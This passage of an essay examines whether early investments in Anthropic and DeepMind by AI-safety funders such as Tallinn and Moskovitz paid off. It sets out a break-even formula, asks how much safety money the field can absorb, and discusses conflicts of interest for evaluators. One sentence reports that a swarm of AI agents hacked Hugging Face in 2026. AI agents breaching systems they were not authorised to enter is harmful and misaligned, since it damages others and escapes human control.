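The paper values exceed the sums invested because Anthropic's share price rose. If the estimate of Tallinn's stake is right, it was worth at least 76 times what he paid. Most of that value is still on paper because Anthropic was private until November and a lock-up now covers most early holders' shares. Tallinn said in a 2025 online discussion that a shortage of ready cash was one limit on his grants.

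None of the money that investors have received can be traced to safety work, which is all that "None" means in the table. FTX's proceeds went to creditors. Tallinn and Musk were already so rich when Google bought DeepMind that nobody can tell whether the sale changed their giving. Anthropic's founders have had their cash for barely two weeks. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now Macroscopic Ventures, may already have made grants from Anthropic profits without announcing it.

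The investors have nonetheless given a great deal of money from other sources to AI safety, and those grants did not depend on Anthropic's success. Tallinn's $144 million came mainly from cryptocurrency, and the $519 million that Coefficient committed in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from Facebook shares.

Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from the listing and the private share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). It can spend this money on computers and staff now, while most of the people who have promised to fund safety work must wait until at least spring 2027 to sell or donate their shares.

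### A break-even test

Tallinn uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether an action does good or harm overall. An investment that sped up AI slightly and later paid for a great deal of safety work has this problem. A simple test compares the two effects:

v = R ÷ (p × a)

R is the money recycled into safety work, p is the chance that the company would not have raised the invested money elsewhere, and a is the number of days by which the investment brought forward more capable AI across the whole field in that case. The expected acceleration is p × a days, so the break-even price of a day is v = R / (p × a). Someone who would give up more than v in safety funding to delay AI by one day should count the investment as a loss.

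Two examples with invented inputs show how much the test's result can vary. The first resembles a large early stake in Anthropic. The investor recycles $9 billion. There was a 10% chance that the company would not have raised the money elsewhere, and in that case the investment sped up AI by 180 days. The expected acceleration is therefore 18 days, and v is $500 million a day.

The second case resembles a small stake in DeepMind. The investor gives $5 million to AI safety, and the investment has a 2% chance of having sped up AI by 180 days. The expected acceleration is 3.6 days, and v is about $1.4 million a day. This investor was a fifth as likely as the first to have made a difference but had only 1/1,800 as much money to give, so the investment is a loss even if delay is valued much less.

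At $500 million, one day would cost far more than the roughly $3 million a day that Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, a little over $1 billion for the year. If a one-day delay were worth only one more day of that work, the first investment would have gained far more than it cost, and the second would be a loss.

But a delay would also postpone any catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI kills all 8 billion people. Postponing that by a day gains, on average, 800 million days of life, or about 2.2 million years. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, or about $100 per year of life, so at that rate the delay is worth about $220 million. At a 25% chance of catastrophe, it is worth about $550 million, and the first investment becomes a loss.

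That calculation is crude, and it leaves out the main reason people in the field want a delay, which is that more time might make the catastrophe less likely. It also leaves out the harm of waiting longer for AI's benefits. About 170,000 people die every day, and someone who expects AI to cure most diseases would put a much lower value on delay, perhaps even a negative one. The test is hardest to pass for investors who fear AI most, since they should value each day of delay most. Tallinn expects extinction within years if people lose control of AI, so he can hardly put a low value on a day. But he presumably also thinks that safety grants do far more good than ordinary charity, so he should be willing to give up fewer safety dollars for each day of delay.

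### Which input matters most

Doubling R has the same effect on v as halving p or a, so the most important input is the one with the widest plausible range. The table starts from the $9 billion example and changes one input at a time over a guessed range.

| Input changed | Break-even price at the low end | Break-even price at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| R, from $0.9 billion to $15 billion | $50 million a day | $833 million a day |
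| p, from 2% to 50% | $2.5 billion a day | $100 million a day |
| a, from 6 days to 360 days | $15 billion a day | $250 million a day |

Better evidence about the number of days of acceleration would do more to settle the argument than a more precise estimate of anyone's shares. Six days is reasonable if rivals would have reached the same point almost as soon, while a year is possible if Anthropic's existence made all its competitors move faster.

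R is the only input that investors can still change, and it can be zero. FTX recycled nothing, so by this test its investment was a loss if it caused any acceleration at all. Tallinn has not announced a plan for his Anthropic shares. If he spent all the proceeds on something other than AI safety, his investment would also be a loss by this test, however small its effect on the company.

R should also include only money that safety groups would not otherwise have received. Moskovitz and Tuna could keep giving at their current rate for about a decade without the Anthropic shares, so the first several billion dollars from those shares might merely replace Facebook money. The money's value also depends on when it is granted. If a dollar granted later does 30% as much good as one granted at the start, $9 billion granted later is worth $2.7 billion at the start, and v falls from $500 million to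 $150 million a day.

Gifts by Anthropic's founders and staff could raise v. If the company would have gone without the money, an investor who is blamed for the acceleration also deserves some credit for gifts that depended on the company's success. If those gifts came to $20 billion for AI safety and would not have happened without the investment, spreading them over 180 days would add about $111 million a day to v. That is an upper limit, because losing one investor would more likely have delayed Anthropic's growth a little than caused the company to fail, and most of the gifts would still have followed.

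The size of those gifts is disputed. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, doubts that all the new millionaires will be as generous as they promise, because people who judge actions by their consequences can easily convince themselves that keeping the money serves the general good. She also cites a former employee who recalls that Anthropic asked him in a job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said he would, but was unsure whether the job depended on it, and he left before he received any shares. His account suggests that Anthropic took giving seriously early on, but a promise made while seeking a job is weak evidence of how someone will later use $10 million.

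### Granting the money at once

Instead of financing an AI company, an investor could have given the same money to safety groups immediately. In Tallinn's case, investing looks far better in hindsight. If he gives safety groups half the proceeds of an investment that grew 76-fold, they receive 38 times what he invested. Immediate grants would have been better only if an early dollar did more than 38 times as much good as a later one.

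A few early grants may have been that good, including Berger's best example, the $250,000 for the student project that became the training programme MATS. But there were not $200 million worth of such projects in 2021. Tallinn's grants to all causes that year came to $22 million, and Berger says the field lacked talented people and clear ideas as well as money. Much of a sudden extra $200 million would probably have gone to weaker projects or gone unspent.

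The choice between investing and making grants immediately was much closer for someone who could not know that Anthropic would succeed. Suppose that in 2021 an investor saw a 5% chance of multiplying the money 76 times and a 95% chance of losing it all, for an average multiple of 3.8. If half the proceeds went to safety work, immediate grants would have been better if early dollars did more than 1.9 times as much good as later ones. Many people in the field would have accepted that figure, since early recruits go on to train others.

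An investor could split the money between grants and shares. The best early projects were cheap, so a rich donor could have paid for all of them and invested the rest. Tallinn and Moskovitz more or less did this, and they probably missed good grants because they lacked staff or ideas rather than because they had spent the money on shares.

Grants can also speed up AI, as Moskovitz and Tuna's $30 million grant to OpenAI may have done. A donor who funded only independent safety research would have avoided that problem, but making grants instead of investments does not by itself keep money away from AI developers.

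### Holding something else

An investor could also have put the money into assets that did not finance an AI company, and made grants from them later. Tallinn's cryptocurrency, for example, probably paid for most of his grants so far. Ether's lowest price of the year almost tripled between 2021 and 2024, but an investor could not have relied on such a rise, since the price fell by about two-thirds during 2022.

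An index fund, which owns small amounts of hundreds of companies, would have been steadier. If it had doubled an investor's money between 2021 and 2026, $100 million would have become $200 million, compared with about $7.6 billion from Anthropic at Tallinn's minimum multiple. In the break-even test, R is the difference between what safety groups receive from the two investments. Subtracting the index fund amount hardly changes the result for Anthropic, but it matters for DeepMind. Large American shares rose about 40% between January 2012 and January 2014, so Musk's $5 million might have become $7 million anyway. Choosing DeepMind would then have added roughly $5 million to $13 million for safety work, even if he had given every dollar to it.

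Index funds also own technology companies, so they do not avoid AI altogether. But they mostly buy existing shares, and the companies receive no money from those purchases. The same is now true when anyone buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq, which helps the company much less than Tallinn's investment did in 2021.

Tallinn's argument that AI shares work like insurance against fast AI progress is the best reason to prefer them to cryptocurrency or an index fund. But he could have gotten this protection without financing a new laboratory. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, was already publicly traded in 2021, and its shares had risen more than tenfold by late 2025. Nvidia shares would have returned much less than Anthropic's, but they would still have risen with AI progress, and buying them from other shareholders would have given Nvidia no cash.

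Nvidia would have been the better choice for an investor who put the probability or size of the acceleration near the top of the ranges above. But if the investor believed venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, choosing Nvidia would have meant giving up billions of dollars for very little delay.

### How much money the field can use

R overstates the good a fortune does if safety groups cannot spend it well. Pollard reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The first hypothetical investor has more than that, $9 billion, for AI safety alone.

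People are the main constraint. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including salary, computing and administration, a billion dollars pays for about 3,300 researchers for a year. The highest of the earlier estimates of future gifts by Anthropic's founders and staff, $8 billion a year, would pay for almost 27,000, far more than the programmes that train safety researchers could supply. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

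Some groups have shown they can grow quickly and do useful work. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Redwood was one of the two main groups OpenAI asked to analyse the breach. Berger told Semafor that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that governments' AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Redwood's new researchers could later work for regulators.

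Independent safety groups could spend a lot of money on computing time without hiring anyone. Large experiments on capable models are expensive, and these groups have far less computing power than the companies. But someone still has to design the experiments and check the results, so staffing would still limit how much the groups could spend, though the limit would be higher.

Each additional dollar does gradually less good as a group's budget grows, but there is no fixed sum beyond which money becomes useless. Coefficient's commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, though some of the 2026 money covers several years. If good groups can keep doubling in size, the field might be able to spend $2 billion to $3 billion a year well by 2028, though this is a guess. At that rate, Tallinn's and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares alone could pay for most of a decade of work.

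These donors will also compete to fund the same projects. Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute have followed similar policies. If Anthropic's shares do well, most of these donors will have more to give at about the same time, and so will Anthropic's staff. Each of them might assume that a dollar given later is worth 30 cents, but if they all give at once, it could be worth much less. Adding up estimates made for each donor separately therefore overstates the value of the later grants.

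### Depending on one share price

None of these calculations accounts for the risk of relying on a single company. Tallinn's stake lost about $1.6 billion in value on Anthropic's second day of trading. A safety group that hires people because it expects funding from such a fortune may have to lay them off after a bad year, as groups that relied on FTX found in 2022.

According to someone Transformer interviewed, charities would not have to return grants funded by honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. In that respect, a crash would be less damaging than FTX's collapse.

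A more awkward problem is that what helps safety may lower Anthropic's share price. A law that stopped companies from training larger models, for example, would probably make the shares much less valuable. A group funded by Anthropic shareholders might still campaign for such a law, and Tallinn already funds groups that want to slow AI down. But the group's leaders would be aware that success would probably reduce its income.

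Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, makes the much stronger accusation that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot assess Anthropic independently. He says that Moskovitz put Anthropic shares worth $500 million into Good Ventures, that their value grew to more than $7.7 billion, and that Good Ventures funds the organisations METR depends on. If Anthropic failed, he argues, many of METR's funders would fail too.

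The evidence does not support most of this. The nonprofit that holds the shares is not publicly known, and a spokesman for the couple declined to name it. The $7.7 billion is also probably too high for September, when Bass was writing. Anthropic's share price rose about tenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, which would make $500 million of shares worth a little over $5 billion. The company's valuation rose nearly sixteenfold, which would give almost $7.8 billion, but it rose more than the share price because the company issued new shares.

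The couple's giving would not end with Anthropic either. Even if the foundation held the $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, the stock would have made up a little under half of its portfolio, not the majority that Bass claims. This assumes that the rest of the roughly $10 billion that Forbes reported in November 2025 had kept its value.

A milder version of his complaint is reasonable. An evaluator should not rely on people who gain when the company it is testing does well, because their money can affect its work even if they apply no pressure. The same concern applies to evaluations of Anthropic's rivals. Redwood worked on a breach for OpenAI while its largest known funder got most of its money from a couple who had backed Anthropic. There is no sign that this affected Redwood's work, but OpenAI would have had reason to ask whether it did.

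### Whether owners can criticise

The critic who debated Tallinn in 2025 argued that buying shares in a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both spoken out anyway. During Anthropic's first weeks on the stock market, Tallinn called for a halt to training and complained that no government had understood what unregulated AI could soon do, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026).

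"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said on the day of the listing, in a New York Times report that Jacobine (2026) reproduces at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He thought Anthropic and every other company at the frontier should slow down. According to the same report, he had served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, a closer connection to the company than was previously clear. This gave him a chance to object in private, but he evidently did not persuade Anthropic to stop competing for the lead.

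The willingness of two billionaires to speak out is weak evidence about everyone else. Neither needs a job in the field or anyone's approval for a grant. A researcher who hopes for money from Anthropic's staff has more to lose, and no one will know if that researcher keeps quiet. Both investors also aimed much of their criticism at the industry as a whole, which is less risky for an Anthropic shareholder than singling out Anthropic.

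*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects Anthropic's staff to influence the AI safety field without any deliberate plan. ("Moloch" is a nickname for a bad result that nobody wants but that many separate choices produce.) The donors share friends, advisers, information and a financial interest in Anthropic, so their gifts may favour similar groups. The essay acknowledges that drug company employees often donate to groups that criticise their industry, and that some Anthropic staff may fund campaigns to pause AI, but argues that a general tendency would be enough to shape the field. It treats this as a prediction that can be tested once the donations arrive.

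Other funders may limit the effect. The essay lists government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and foundations outside effective altruism, including Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan. Their funding would have to grow a great deal to balance that of Coefficient and the Anthropic donors, but a group that criticizes Anthropic needs only one or two funders with no stake in it.

Another conflict arises when staff move between funders and Anthropic. A grantmaker who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody involved owns shares. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving to help design Claude's character after nearly seven years of research into how much weight Open Philanthropy should give to AI. He was open about the move and wrote that he spoke only for himself, though he showed the post to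 both organisations' communications staff before publishing it.

### Investment as endorsement

The critic also argued that outsiders reasonably see an investment as approval. An engineer deciding whether to join Anthropic in 2021 could see that people known for fearing AI had paid to start it. If that helped Anthropic hire, it also sped the company up, and a full estimate of *a* would already include this effect. The harm to public debate is separate. Politicians and journalists may conclude that a company can't be very dangerous if the people who warn about AI own part of it.

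The critic suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a company before investing in it. Job applicants could then judge the company for themselves, and the public could later check whether its leaders had addressed the concerns. Tallinn replied that he almost never worries that a start-up will do more harm than good unless it works on AI, so he would have needed to list concerns for only a few of his investments. That makes the proposal easier to adopt. Moskovitz's explanation that he invested for safety and not for racing would have been more useful in 2021, when Anthropic was choosing its strategy, than on the day it went public.

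### Conflict rules

Funders have tried to manage these conflicts mainly through disclosure. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) traces the family's ties to effective altruism back to 2008 and accuses the Amodeis of playing them down. Karnofsky has been fairly open. When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother. Both Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Karnofsky has since written that he often begins meetings by mentioning the conflict, and that such conflicts mostly work through self-deception.

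Disclosing a conflict of interest lets others discount a person's advice, but it doesn't make the advice better. According to the critic who debated Tallinn, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic. If so, one of the most important decisions in this history rested partly on the advice of a founder's husband, who has since joined the company himself. Barring him from decisions about Anthropic would have addressed the conflict more directly than disclosure.

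Moskovitz and Tuna went further by giving up their shares. But because they won't name the nonprofit that received the shares, grant recipients can't tell whether their money comes from it. The couple would lose some privacy by naming it, but doing so would show whether much of Bass's complaint is justified.

Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation" and told Semafor that it lacks the personal stakes others have in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. That is true of Coefficient as an organisation, since it does not seem to own Anthropic shares, but less true of the people around it, given its main funders' investment, its former leader's marriage and its work advising Anthropic staff on their donations.

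Tallinn relies on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, which makes it harder for him to favour groups that are kind to Anthropic, although he keeps the final say. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models could also protect itself by refusing money from large shareholders, or by asking for several years' funding in cash at the start so that a fall in the shares or an unwelcome report could not affect that funding.

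Selling the shares would deal with both the conflict and the dependence on one company. Once the lock-up ends, the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz's stake could sell on a fixed timetable and put the money into a broad fund, and Tallinn could do the same. They would give up any further rise in Anthropic's share price, and Tallinn would lose the insurance against fast AI progress that he wanted when he bought. If, as he told the BBC, he thinks the dangerous period is only a few years away, he has little time left to benefit from that insurance and good reason to start selling shares to fund grants.
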